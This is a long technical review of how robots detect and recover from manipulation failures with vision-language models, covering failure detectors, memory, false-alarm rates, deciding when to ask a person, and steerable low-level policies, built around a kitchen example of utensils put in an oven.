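*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARMOR, a detector for failures that don't fit a fixed list. Warehouses have many logs that record only whether an attempt worked, and few written explanations of what went wrong. ARMOR learns from both, with one output for whether the attempt worked and another for the explanation. It then revises its answer over several rounds and keeps the version with the lowest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

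In one warehouse video, a robot moved a book from one bin to another. AHA labeled this a grasp failure. ARMOR first described a collision, but by the third round it reported that the robot had picked up the book and the cover had fallen off. A list of gripper faults is unlikely to include a detached cover, and recognizing it as a failure requires knowing that books should keep their covers. On one simulated test set, the full system scored 0.72 for its explanations, compared with 0.46 for a version that gave a single answer, but detection accuracy rose only from 90% to 92%. The extra rounds mostly help work out what went wrong, which a robot needs to know before it can choose a correction.

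### What the detector would have to know

The robot put the spatula in the oven, as its subtask specified, so even a perfect detector checking for that would find no failure. To find the mistake, the detector has to compare the subtask with what the person asked for.

Guardian does this when it checks plans, and it caught 90% of those that gave an object the wrong destination or state. That is encouraging, because the oven error began as a bad plan. But a language model made the errors in this test by altering correct plans, so the instruction probably often indicated the right destination. "Put away all the utensils" doesn't name a destination, so the detector has to infer it from general knowledge of what ovens are for and where people keep spatulas. A simple rule against putting things in ovens wouldn't work, since many people keep their baking trays there.

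The timing of the detector's images also matters. If the robot has shut the utensils in the oven, comparing images from before and after the task can't show where they went, so the detector needs images taken during the task or a record of the robot's actions.

### The plate on the floor

A robot's own records can also be wrong. Levine told The Peterman Post about an experiment in which a robot had to wash plates with a sponge and put them on a drying rack. It kept a written "scratch pad of memory", in which it noted that there were three plates and listed the ones it had cleaned. It dropped the gray plate on the floor and then moved its base, which put the plate out of sight. The robot then recorded that plate as cleaned.

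From then on, nothing prompted the robot to go back, because the plate was no longer in the sink and the notes recorded the work as done. A detector that compared only the current image with the notes might also have missed the mistake, unless it counted the plates on the rack. The drop would have been easy to see in images from a few seconds earlier, so the robot needed a detailed memory of recent events as well as a summary of the whole job.

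Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, which Torne, Pertsch and colleagues added to Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model in *MEM* (March 2026), has both. For recent events, the low-level policy receives a short series of camera frames. In the main training stage, these were the current frame and five earlier ones, a second apart, and later training extended the series to as much as 54 seconds. The model merges information from the earlier frames into its representation of the current one and discards the rest, so most of the network processes no more data than it would for a single image.

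To track events over the longer term, the high-level policy updates a written summary of what has happened so far each time it chooses the next subtask. The researchers created training examples by giving a language model the list of subtasks from a recorded run, marked by whether each had succeeded, and asking it to keep only what was still relevant. For example, three sentences about bowls of different colors might become "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet".

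A simpler method, keeping a list of every command the high-level policy has issued, worked much worse. In demonstrations, a command such as "pick up bowl" usually appears once, but a robot that keeps missing the bowl may issue it four times in a row, and the policy has rarely trained on such lists. Torne (2026), in *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, also calls the simple list "not physically accurate", since it records what the robot set out to do, whereas MEM's notes are supposed to change only when something has actually happened.

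Accurate notes depend on the robot recognizing what happened. During training, the language model gets a label showing whether each subtask succeeded, but during a real job the high-level policy has to judge this from what it sees. If it mistakes a dropped plate for a finished one, the notes will be wrong, and the robot needs accurate notes to detect failures over a long job. Levine didn't say whether the dishwashing robot was using MEM, but that robot's scratch pad has the same weakness.

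Torne and colleagues tested both kinds of memory by having robots fetch the items for a recipe in unfamiliar kitchens and clean a messy kitchen, tasks that required up to 15 minutes of memory. Removing either the recent frames or the notes made the robot perform worse. Without the frames, it could lose track of how long it had been scrubbing a plate and get stuck. Without the notes, it lost track of which steps it had finished and which doors it had left open. In a shorter test, a person hid an object in one of four drawers. A policy without memory could only guess which one, while a robot with MEM's recent frames could reliably go to the right drawer. A robot that has shut utensils in an oven must likewise remember where they are to get them out again.

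A robot that remembers recent frames can also react to a failure without a separate failure detector. In two tests, a robot had to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in the training data for that task, and open a fridge with no visible sign of which side the hinge was on. The researchers trained policies with and without memory on the same human corrections. The policy without memory tended to repeat the same failed movement because the scene looked much the same after each failure as before it. The policy with memory changed its grip or tried the other side of the door. *[Paper Notes] MEM* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper, puts the improvement at about 11% for the chopstick and 62% for the fridge. Physical Intelligence argues that since models that never make mistakes are very hard to build, adapting within one or two attempts is a powerful alternative.

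But these were execution errors, and the robot had trained on corrections for the same two tasks. MEM also keeps its notes short by leaving out failed attempts, which could cause trouble in the oven case. The omissions keep the notes similar to the training data, but the robot needs to remember that the drawer is jammed. The language model that writes the training notes is instructed to keep whatever still matters, so it could learn to keep such facts, but that would require training runs in which a drawer stayed jammed.

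### Nine false alarms an hour

Even a good detector can be a nuisance on a robot that works all day. Suppose it checks for failure every two seconds, and each check has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm. Suppose also that the robot has three real failures an hour, and the detector catches 90% of them. Then:

false alarms per hour: 1,800 × 0.005 = 9

real failures caught per hour: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

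share of alarms that are real: 2.7 / (2.7 + 9) = 23%

More than three quarters of the alarms are false, because there are far more chances to raise a false alarm than a real one. Catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only to 25%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 75%. Tests like those of SAFE and Guardian don't make this obvious, because about half of their examples are failures, and most robots in use would fail far less often.

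A false-alarm rate that is low per check can be high per run. If the detector checks every two seconds and the checks are independent, a rate of 0.5% per check gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a one-minute run. This is close to the 15% per run that Gu and colleagues allowed in one of their analyses. In practice, the checks aren't independent, because images taken two seconds apart are nearly the same. A reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause another at the next check. Waiting for two alarms in a row would therefore remove fewer false alarms than it would with independent checks, and it would delay the response to every real failure.

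Whether the robot should stop for an alarm depends on how much trouble stopping prevents and how much time it wastes. With nine false alarms for every 2.7 real ones, catching a real failure has to save more than 3.3 times what a needless interruption wastes. If each interruption takes 30 seconds, a real alarm has to save at least 100 seconds of trouble on average. Catching plastic in a hot oven easily saves that much, but catching a missed grasp probably doesn't, since the policy might simply have tried again. If every alarm calls a person, that person gets about 12 calls an hour, most of them pointless, and may start to ignore them.

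Interruptions can also cause failures, because the robot may redo something that was already right. Pacaud and colleagues tested this on a real arm with three tasks, letting it replan or retry up to three times when the detector reported a problem. With Guardian, successes rose from 34 to 44 out of 60 under normal conditions, and from 9 to 38 out of 60 when a person moved or swapped objects during the task. The same VLM without the failure training raised successes from 9 to 25 when someone interfered, but lowered them from 34 to 28 under normal conditions. That drop could be due to chance, though it occurred in all three tasks. The researchers attribute it to the model being poor at identifying what had failed.

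Having a fast detector trigger a slower one can reduce false alarms. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to answer with written reasoning, so it couldn't check every two seconds, but it could review 12 alarms an hour. If its mistakes were unrelated to the fast detector's, it would dismiss all but 0.8 of the nine false alarms and confirm about 2.1 of the 2.7 real ones. About 72% of the remaining alarms would then be real, but the system would catch only 68% of all failures instead of 90%.

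This arrangement wouldn't help with the oven if nothing there triggered the fast detector. The semantic detector would need its own triggers, such as a change of plan or a step that is hard to undo. Guardian wrongly rejected 8% of valid plans. At that rate, a robot that changed its plan six times an hour and had each new plan checked would raise only about one false alarm every two hours. In the kitchen, the check should have run when the robot gave up on the drawer and before it opened the oven.

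## Choosing a correction

A failure detector can stop a robot at a jammed drawer, but the robot must still choose what to do next. It could retry the step, return to an earlier one, put displaced objects back in place, change the plan, or ask a person. Robots have made some of these choices since the early 1970s.

### From written conditions to language models

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, moved between rooms and pushed boxes. For each action, researchers had written down the conditions it required and the facts it changed. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, described how a plan monitor used these descriptions to recover. For every step, the monitor had a list of the conditions the rest of the plan needed. After each action, it searched backward from the end of the plan for the latest step whose list was satisfied,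 and continued from there. If it found none, the planner made a new plan.

Suppose the plan is to open a drawer, pick up a spoon and put the spoon inside. If the spoon falls on the way, the drawer is still open but the gripper is empty, so the latest step that can still work is picking up the spoon. The robot goes back to that step without a special rule for dropped spoons. If someone has already opened the drawer, the robot skips the first step.

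The method can't account for anything the descriptions omit. When a drawer jams, the written conditions for opening it may all still hold, because the drawer is closed and the robot is in front of it. The monitor would then choose to open it again, however often that failed. The planner would also accept an oven as storage if the only written requirements were a door and enough room.

Fifty years later, language models supplied some of the missing knowledge. In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a language model chose a robot's next skill from a fixed set. After each skill, other models or a person added a short text about whether it had worked, which objects were in view, or what the person wanted. The language model then chose again based on the whole record. It could repeat a failed grasp, switch to another object or follow a changed request, although nobody had written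 conditions for these cases. But it received feedback only as text, and a message that the drawer hadn't opened didn't include the reason. It also couldn't invent a movement outside its set of skills.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) gave the language model more information by turning camera images, sound and the robot's own state into a written summary of the whole run. The model first checked whether the robot had reached each subgoal. If the robot had missed one, the model searched the detailed record for the cause. If the robot had reached them all and the task had still failed, the plan was wrong. The model then explained the failure and wrote a new plan. It could tell an execution error from a bad plan, but only after the run had failed, and only if the summary included the relevant detail. The evidence was also limited, as REFLECT's dataset, RoboFail, has 100 simulated examples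 and 30 real ones, according to *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### Going back a step

Retrying makes sense if a failure was partly bad luck, such as a gripper closing slightly to one side of a spoon, and if the attempt left everything else as it was. Otherwise, the robot may have to return to an earlier step.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, try to do this before the failure is complete. They use a language model to divide demonstrations into subtasks, then train a VLA on them to also output how far the current subtask has progressed and whether it is finished. When progress reaches 90%, a VLM examines images from two cameras and decides whether to continue. If it predicts a failure, it picks the earliest subtask that would restore whatever is missing. For example, if the gripper has dropped an object on the way, the robot goes back to the grasp. This is similar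 to Shakey's search, except that a VLM judges the conditions from images and nobody has to write them down.

The robot then runs its recorded movements in reverse until it reaches the start of that subtask. For the new attempt, the system generates eight candidate movements and picks the one with the smallest average distance from the others. Policies that imitate successful demonstrations tend to produce good movements more consistently than bad ones, so the most typical candidate is a reasonable choice.

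On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 89.3% to 95.3%, and success on the longest tasks rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. Much of this gain may come from how the system picks movements. When it picked a movement at random after each step back, the average was 92.5%. When it used the most typical movement at the start and at every transition, without asking the VLM whether to go back, the average was 96.9%, though runs took about twice as long.

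The VLM also predicted too many failures. When Ma and colleagues ended every run in which it predicted a failure and counted that run as failed, the success rate fell from 89.3% to 79.7%. Roughly one run in ten would therefore have succeeded without any intervention. In simulation, an unnecessary step back only wastes time.

Reversing the arm's movements doesn't always reverse their effects, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes it does. For example, a spoon that has slipped between the bars of an oven rack won't be where the gripper released it. If a drawer is jammed, all eight candidates would probably be pulls on the handle, so the most typical one would be another pull.

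### Working out what to change

Some failures need a more exact correction. *NeurVLA*, a method Liu, Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses programs to measure the scene. In their example, a robot has to put a cube into the lower drawer of a cabinet and has just opened the drawer. The program finds that the drawer is open by only 4 centimeters, when the task needs 16, whereas a simple check would find it open and move on. The program also finds that the gripper isn't holding the cube. It therefore adds two corrections to the plan, first pulling the drawer out further and then grasping and lifting the cube.

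A second program predicts how points on the drawer and the cube will move under this plan. It predicts that the drawer will hit the cube, so the robot must first move the cube 20 centimeters to the left. The program keeps revising the plan until it predicts no collision. A VLM then rewrites the checks and their results as written reasoning, and the VLA trains on this reasoning and the matching actions to learn to do the same by itself. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates on several simulated benchmarks and also tested the method on real tasks, including folding a towel twice. Programs like these can check a drawer's width or predict a collision, but they can't tell from an oven's measurements that it is the wrong place for spoons.

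In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a VLM draw the correction on the camera image, because VLAs often follow written corrections poorly. The VLM uses seven symbols. A straight arrow shows where the gripper should move, with red for forward or back, green for left or right and blue for up or down. A curved arrow shows how it should turn. A crosshair marks the correct object or area, and two linked crosshairs mark things that should line up. The other symbols are a label for opening or closing the gripper, a stop sign, and a rewind sign that returns the gripper or an object to an earlier state.

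To train the VLM, the researchers collected 5,202 recordings of real robots, 4,545 of them failures. People marked the recordings with these symbols, and a larger VLM used the marks to draft explanations, which people then checked. General models without this training could usually detect a failure but not locate it. In 93% of test videos, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, but it identified the subtask where the failure began in only 14%. The trained model identified that subtask in 93%. However, 87% of the recordings in the full dataset are failures, so a model could score about as well as GPT-4o on detection by always predicting failure.

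On a real two-armed robot, the trained VLM supervised π0.5 in three tasks that weren't in the VLM's training data. With a conventional controller moving the arm to the marked points, successes rose from 32 to 47 out of 63. When π0.5 had learned to follow the symbols itself, they rose from 33 to 46. But in the task that began with opening a drawer, the conventional controller raised successes only from 10 to 12 out of 21. These corrections were also about movement. The VLM can write advice on changing the plan, but the robot didn't use it in these trials, and none of the symbols can mark a drawer as unusable for the rest of the job.

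### How much a correct diagnosis helps

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that identifying what went wrong helps a robot choose a better correction. FAER, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, tests this on 3,323 episodes in simulated homes in which a robot drops an object, fails to find one or fails to grasp one. In separate stages, a model has to detect whether something went wrong, classify the failure, describe it, and give the next action. In the main test, each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake can affect later answers.

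| Accuracy on FAER, from images | Detection | Classification | Description | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 74.7% | 60.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.9% | 81.4% | 44.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 74.7% | 31.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.3% | 66.7% | 36.2% | 62.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% on detection, because half the examples are normal. Newer models may well do better, but the differences between the stages are informative. When GPT-4o was given the true answers to the earlier questions, its corrections were 99.7% accurate, even without images. If a model already knows that the salmon is on the floor, the remedy is to pick it up, so FAER's correction question mostly tests whether the model has understood the failure. It doesn't test whether the model can choose between several plausible remedies, which a robot has to do even after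 it has correctly described a spatula in an oven.

*Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) studies failures whose causes are harder to see. In its simulated task, one robot arm turns and holds a key while the other pushes a door. The door opens only if both arms act at the same time and the push exceeds a hidden threshold. An attempt can therefore fail because one arm was late, the push was too weak, or both.

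The researchers replayed 386 such failures with different corrections. When only the timing was wrong, fixing it opened the door in 127 of 133 cases. When only the push was too weak, pushing harder worked in 81 of 134. For the 119 failures with both causes, fixing the timing alone worked three times and pushing harder alone never did, but doing both worked 81 times.

A robot that named one cause and corrected only that one would have repaired 211 of the 386 failures within two tries. Knowing the true cause raised this to 297, but a simple rule did equally well. Under this rule, the robot checks whether the arms acted at the same time, applies the matching correction, and applies both corrections if that fails. Knowing the true cause helped mainly on the first try, when it repaired 289 failures and the rule repaired 200. This matters most when a wrong first try could break something. Applying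 both corrections from the start would also have repaired 297, but with 386 harder pushes instead of 323.

Watching a failed attempt doesn't always reveal the full cause. When the arm with the key was late, the other arm's push looked the same whether or not it would have been strong enough, so the robot could find out only by fixing the timing and trying again. Similarly, when a drawer jams, the robot may have pulled too gently, a ladle may be caught inside, or there may be a child lock. The robot may have to pull a little harder or look through the gap to find out which.

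Bonin and colleagues also found that a VLM can represent the right answer without giving it. They paired late-arm failures with weak-push failures at the same door. A simple classifier using the internal activations of Qwen3-VL 8B ranked the late-arm failure higher in about 98% of pairs. The model's yes-or-no answers did so in 37% to 98% of pairs, depending on the question's wording. Levine suspects that the kitchen robot can similarly represent where a spatula belongs without acting on it.

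### Taking the spatula out is only half the correction

Suppose the kitchen robot discovers that it put the utensils in the oven. Retrying wouldn't help, since every movement worked. Running the arm's movements in reverse might retrieve the last spoon, but probably not a spatula that has shifted on the rack. The robot has to restore the scene by finding each utensil and taking it out.

Unlike the old plan, the new one has to account for the drawer still being jammed and the oven not being an acceptable substitute. The robot could free the drawer, leave the utensils on the counter, or look for another drawer with cutlery in it.

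The order of the steps depends on the oven. If it is cold and nobody is about to use it, the robot can first find a better place for the utensils and then move each one only once. If the oven is on, the robot should turn it off first and shouldn't reach inside while it is hot.

Once a plastic spatula has melted in the oven, the robot can no longer put away all the utensils, so its goal has to change to limiting the damage. It should turn off the heat, warn someone about the fumes and the mess, and leave the cleaning until the oven is cool. If it still treated the spatula as a misplaced utensil, it might try to put the melted plastic in a drawer.

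Before acting, a robot should consider how easily it could undo the action, because some effects are permanent. Pulling hard on a stuck drawer might free it or tear off the handle. A cold oven is a safe place for utensils only until someone turns it on.

### When to act and when to ask

Asking a person is often the safest correction, but it takes up that person's time. Let p be the probability that the robot's chosen repair is right. Suppose a right repair costs nothing, a wrong one costs 20, and asking costs 1 and always leads to the right repair. Then:

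average cost of acting: (1 − p) × 20

average cost of asking: 1

Acting is cheaper only if p is above 95%. At 90% confidence, acting costs 2 on average, twice as much as asking.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the penalty for a wrong repair to the penalty for asking. If asking has a penalty of 1 and a wrong repair has a penalty of only 2, perhaps because someone has to move a few spoons, the robot should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong repair could start a fire and has a penalty of 1,000, the robot needs to be more than 99.9% sure. If nobody is home and waiting for an answer raises the penalty for asking to 10, the threshold for a repair with a possible penalty of 20 falls to 50%.

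Sometimes the robot can try a correction before asking for help. Suppose a failed attempt carries a penalty of 0.2 and changes nothing, and asking carries a penalty of 1. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, trying first has an average penalty of (1 − p) × 1.2, which is less than 1 whenever p is above about 17%. One more gentle pull on the drawer is therefore worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Gathering information first can be better still. If a wrong repair carries a penalty of 20, a robot that is 80% sure of its repair faces an average penalty of 4 for acting and 1 for asking. If a closer look adds 0.2 and makes the robot 98% sure of what to do, looking and then acting has an average penalty of only 0.6.

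All of this requires the robot's confidence to be accurate. If the repairs it rates at 97% actually work 85% of the time, the average loss from acting is 3, and the robot should have asked. Tests of software agents suggest that deciding when to ask is difficult. In *HiL Bench*, a benchmark from Scale AI, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask for missing details, even though they had a tool for asking. Reinforcement learning improved this judgment in a model with 32 billion parameters.

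### Instructions to refuse and dangers to recognize

Sometimes the instruction is defective. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to refuse instructions that don't fit the scene. They changed details in a simulated tabletop benchmark, for example by asking the robot to push an orange block when there was none. Other defective instructions referred to a missing shape or object, required a movement the arm couldn't make, posed a safety risk, or were unrelated to the scene. The high-level model learned to output one of two special markers, one to activate the low-level policy and the other to reject the task.

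The tests of RationalVLA began with a defective instruction, followed by a series of ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording. On average, RationalVLA completed 0.94 more of these tasks in a row than the other methods. But the defective instructions were wrong from the start, while the kitchen robot's instruction to "put away all the utensils" was reasonable, and the problem arose only when the drawer jammed. The robot would have had to stop partway through and reject its own idea of using the oven, without abandoning the job.

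A robot has to recognize a danger before it can refuse an unsafe step. Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests for this called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with a method for generating written safety rules from examples of undesirable situations, as an alternative to abstract laws like those in Isaac Asimov's stories.

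*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) based the second version partly on reports from US emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. The leading models of September 2025 named the injury correctly in 92% of written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, where the best score was 74%. A robot needs this second ability to choose a correction. If it were only 74% confident in a repair, it would be well short of the 95% needed in the example above.

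The models also recognized risks less accurately in video than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. In another test, models received a picture and a list of the robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and had to point to objects it could safely handle. Depending on the model, 39% to 75% of responses violated the limits. More reasoning time helped, and newer models have improved. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety constraints and describes the model halting a humanoid robot when a person came near, then resuming once the area cleared.

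*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model responds to danger or uncertainty. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that exceed the robot's limits and trigger a protective stop in an emergency. It also has to keep infeasible or unfamiliar tasks from reaching the VLA, and ask a person for help when the instruction or scene is unclear.

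## Passing the correction to the policy that moves the robot

After a VLM chooses a correction, it usually sends a short sentence to the low-level policy that moves the arm. This helps only if the policy responds with the right movement. A policy trained mostly on commands like "put the spoon in the drawer" may do nothing useful when given "lift the spatula off the oven rack", even if that is the right correction.

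Steerability is the range of commands that a low-level policy can carry out reliably. Suppose a VLM chooses the right correction 90% of the time, and the policy can carry out half of the corrections it receives. The robot then recovers 45% of the time. A perfect VLM would raise this only to 50%, while a policy that could carry out 90% of the corrections would raise it to 81%. Researchers have tested which of the two limits a robot by putting a person in the VLM's place and measuring how much the robot improves.

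### Choosing from a list of skills

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) let a language model choose only skills that the robot had learned. They defined 551 skills for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Without such a list, a language model might respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot has one.

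Their system, SayCan, gives every skill two scores. The language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete the skill from its current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

score = chance that the skill is useful × chance that it succeeds now

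SayCan then adds the chosen skill to the language model's input and repeats the process until the model chooses "done".

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. The plans were correct for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the language model's plans for all 21 requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests because the low-level policy couldn't perform the movements in sequence.

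Multiplying the scores could also lead to a bad choice at a jammed drawer. Suppose the language model gives the drawer a usefulness of 0.60 and the oven 0.05, while the value function detects the jam and gives the drawer a 0.05 chance of success and the oven 0.90. The products are 0.03 for the drawer and 0.045 for the oven. Each estimate is sensible, but the robot still puts the spoons in the oven because the oven's high chance of success outweighs its low usefulness.

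The value function might not detect the jam, since a jammed drawer looks like any other closed drawer. The robot would then pull, fail and carry on, because SayCan records "open the drawer" as a step taken whether or not the drawer moved. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails. Inner Monologue later supplied this feedback as text.

### Sentences that the VLM writes itself

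*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list with sentences written by a VLM. The VLM receives the camera images and a person's request, and outputs a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new command every second, or immediately if the person speaks. The low-level policy that follows these commands is π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence.

To train the two levels, the researchers divided recorded demonstrations into pieces of one to three seconds and labeled each with a command. Software also picked out small corrective movements and gave them labels such as "move the right arm to the left". From the images and label for each piece, a larger VLM then generated a request that could have led to it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The high-level policy learned to turn these requests into the labels. Since every label described something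 the robot had done, the high-level policy mostly learned commands that the low-level policy had also trained on.

This design lets a person correct a semantic error during a task. In one example, a robot clearing a table picked up a bowl to throw it away, and the person said "that's not trash". The VLM identified from the images what "that" referred to, and the robot put the bowl back down.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. In one comparison, an expert typed the commands in place of the VLM. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the averages:

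| Source of the commands | Commands that fit the request and the scene | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 64% |
| Hi Robot's VLM | 76% | 81% |
| Expert person | 100% | 89% |

For π0 alone, an evaluator had to infer the intended command from the robot's behavior. GPT-4o sometimes lost track of the scene after the robot started moving, and once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". Newer models would probably do better, but GPT-4o also had no training on what this robot could do.

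Shi and colleagues conclude that failures came more from reasoning than from movement, which fits the large improvement from 44% to 81%. But Hi Robot was still 19 points short of completing the tasks, and an expert's commands recovered only 8 of those points. The other 11 were lost even when every command was right. These figures are rough, with 60 trials per method, but they suggest that once the VLM was fairly good, the low-level policy limited performance at least as much as the VLM did.

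Shi and colleagues also point out that each level's only information about the other's abilities comes from the training examples. They suggest giving the high-level policy feedback on how well the low-level policy completes each command. Without this feedback, the high-level policy may keep issuing a sensible command that the robot can't follow.

### Six kinds of command

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that poor steerability is a major bottleneck in transferring a VLM's abilities to a robot. The labels in robot datasets are often too uniform and vague to specify the movements a new task needs. But the recordings contain more than their labels describe. A robot that has learned to "wipe the table with the towel on the left" has also learned what a towel looks like, how to grasp one and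 how to move left. To let a VLM use each of these abilities separately, the researchers trained policies on six kinds of command.

| Kind of command | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" | Familiar tasks | Too vague for new ones |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" | Familiar steps and objects | Fails if the policy doesn't recognize the object's name |
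| Atomic motion | "move left" | Small corrections and spatial tasks | May lead to the wrong object |
| Gripper trace | Move along a series of points in the image | Specifies a path | General VLMs are bad at drawing the path |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given point in the image | Objects the policy can't name | Less reliable in clutter |
| Combination | Move right to the object at a given point | Makes up for weaknesses of the other kinds | Too much detail can confuse the policy |

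They used other models to relabel Bridge, an existing dataset of a small robot arm moving household objects and toys, and collected no new robot data. One model listed and located the objects in each scene, and another tracked them through the video. A third, trained on 100 images that people had marked by hand, found the gripper in every frame. Software turned the arm's movements into phrases such as "move left". Google's Gemini 2.0 then used all this information to divide each recording into subtasks and restate each subtask in the various styles.

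This expanded 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands, or about ten per subtask. During training, the software picks one of the matching commands at random for each frame, so the policy learns to connect the same movement with a goal, an object, a direction and a place in the image.

The policy doesn't follow motion commands literally. When the gripper is empty, a command to "move left" tends to make the arm move left and down toward something it could pick up. When the gripper is already holding an object, the arm may carry it left toward a container. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where an arm usually moves left in order to do something. This makes short commands surprisingly effective, but it could cause trouble during a recovery. A robot that has just taken a spatula out of an oven might respond to "move left" by putting the spatula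 into whatever container is on the left.

### A person in the VLM's place

Chen and colleagues then had a person act as the high-level policy. The person watched the robot, interrupted it when necessary, and typed a new command. If the command referred to a place in the image, the person also clicked that place. Commands had to be at least two seconds apart so that the person couldn't steer the arm by hand.

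When the person could use any kind of command, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. The trials included objects whose names didn't appear in the training data and targets in unusual positions. The researchers also tested each kind of command alone. Every other kind did better than task commands, which most VLAs train on. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the policy could grasp an object without recognizing its name. Motions worked best when the task depended on left and right, and were the best single kind overall.

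For these tasks, then, the policy already had nearly all the movements it needed, but with ordinary labels it lacked a command that would produce them. In the Hi Robot test, by contrast, some failures remained even with an expert in charge, though the tasks were different and often more delicate.

The person also did the rest of the recovery, including noticing the errors, choosing the corrections and checking the results, so success near 100% is an upper limit for a VLM in the same role. That rate also applies only to movements that appear in the data in some form. Chen and colleagues say their method doesn't suit LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used to test CycleVLA, because the benchmark's demonstrations show too little variety in how to do each task.

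Some useful corrections also don't fit any of the six kinds, which can specify what to reach for, where to go and which way to move, but not how much force to use. For example, a VLM has no obvious way to instruct the robot to pull a jammed drawer slightly harder, but not hard enough to tear off the handle.

### Reaching for the hammer

Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with a model. In one version, they trained a VLM to write a short explanation of what the robot should do, followed by a command. Gemini added the explanations to the training data afterward, using an image from the start of each subtask. The policy follows each command for five steps before the VLM issues another.

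This system succeeded in 84.6% of trials, compared with 50.5% for OpenVLA, the same type of policy trained on ordinary labels. A version built on π0.5 reached 83.7%, compared with 61.3% for π0.5 alone. The largest gain was in placing objects on a plate or in a pot that stood higher than usual, where success rose from 8% to 83%. Embodied chain-of-thought, in which a single model writes its reasoning before acting, succeeded in 77.5% of trials. Both versions with written explanations did better than this, but without the explanations the OpenVLA version reached only 66.7%.

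The other version uses Gemini 3.0 without further training. Gemini receives a description of the available kinds of command, with their strengths and weaknesses, and a record of earlier images and commands. It has to describe the scene, decide what should happen next, write a candidate command of each kind and pick one. The policy follows that command for 20 steps, and then Gemini receives the result. If the same kind of command has failed to make progress more than once, Gemini must switch to another.

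One task was to put a hammer on a towel, but the robot kept reaching for a vegetable because it mistook the vegetable for the hammer. A VLM that can issue only subtasks may diagnose this correctly and tell the robot to drop the vegetable. But its only command for getting the hammer is still "reach for the hammer", which caused the error. The policy makes the same mistake again, and a better diagnosis wouldn't help.

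When Gemini could use the full range of commands, it reported that the gripper was too low and the hammer was further to the right, then issued the command "move right and up to the hammer handle". Moving up lifts the gripper clear of the vegetable, and moving right brings it toward the hammer. Because the VLM supplies the direction, the robot no longer depends on the policy to recognize the hammer.

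A similar loop occurred when the robot had to put a screw on a plate and the VLM could only give it subtasks. Four times, the VLM told the robot to grasp the screw, but the robot picked up a piece of corn twice and then a mushroom twice. The VLM recognized each mistake, had the robot release the object, and repeated the command. The correction was reasonable, but the robot didn't carry it out.

Over ten tasks, the robot made 84% of the possible progress when Gemini could choose among the kinds of command, and 64% when it could issue only subtasks. That difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. When Gemini was told to issue commands without reasoning first, progress fell to 78%, a drop that could be chance. For a strong general model, the wider range of commands seems to have helped more than the extra reasoning. The smaller VLM in the first version clearly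 benefited from both.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the VLM could not predict which commands the policy would follow. For example, after the robot had put an object in the right place, the VLM might correctly command the next step, but the policy would sometimes pick up the same object again. Telling the robot to move away without grasping anything would have worked better, but the VLM rarely found this solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that VLMs could learn which commands work through reinforcement learning, using the policy's responses. SteerVLA similarly divides driving between a VLM and a steerable policy.

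### Adding pictures to the prompt

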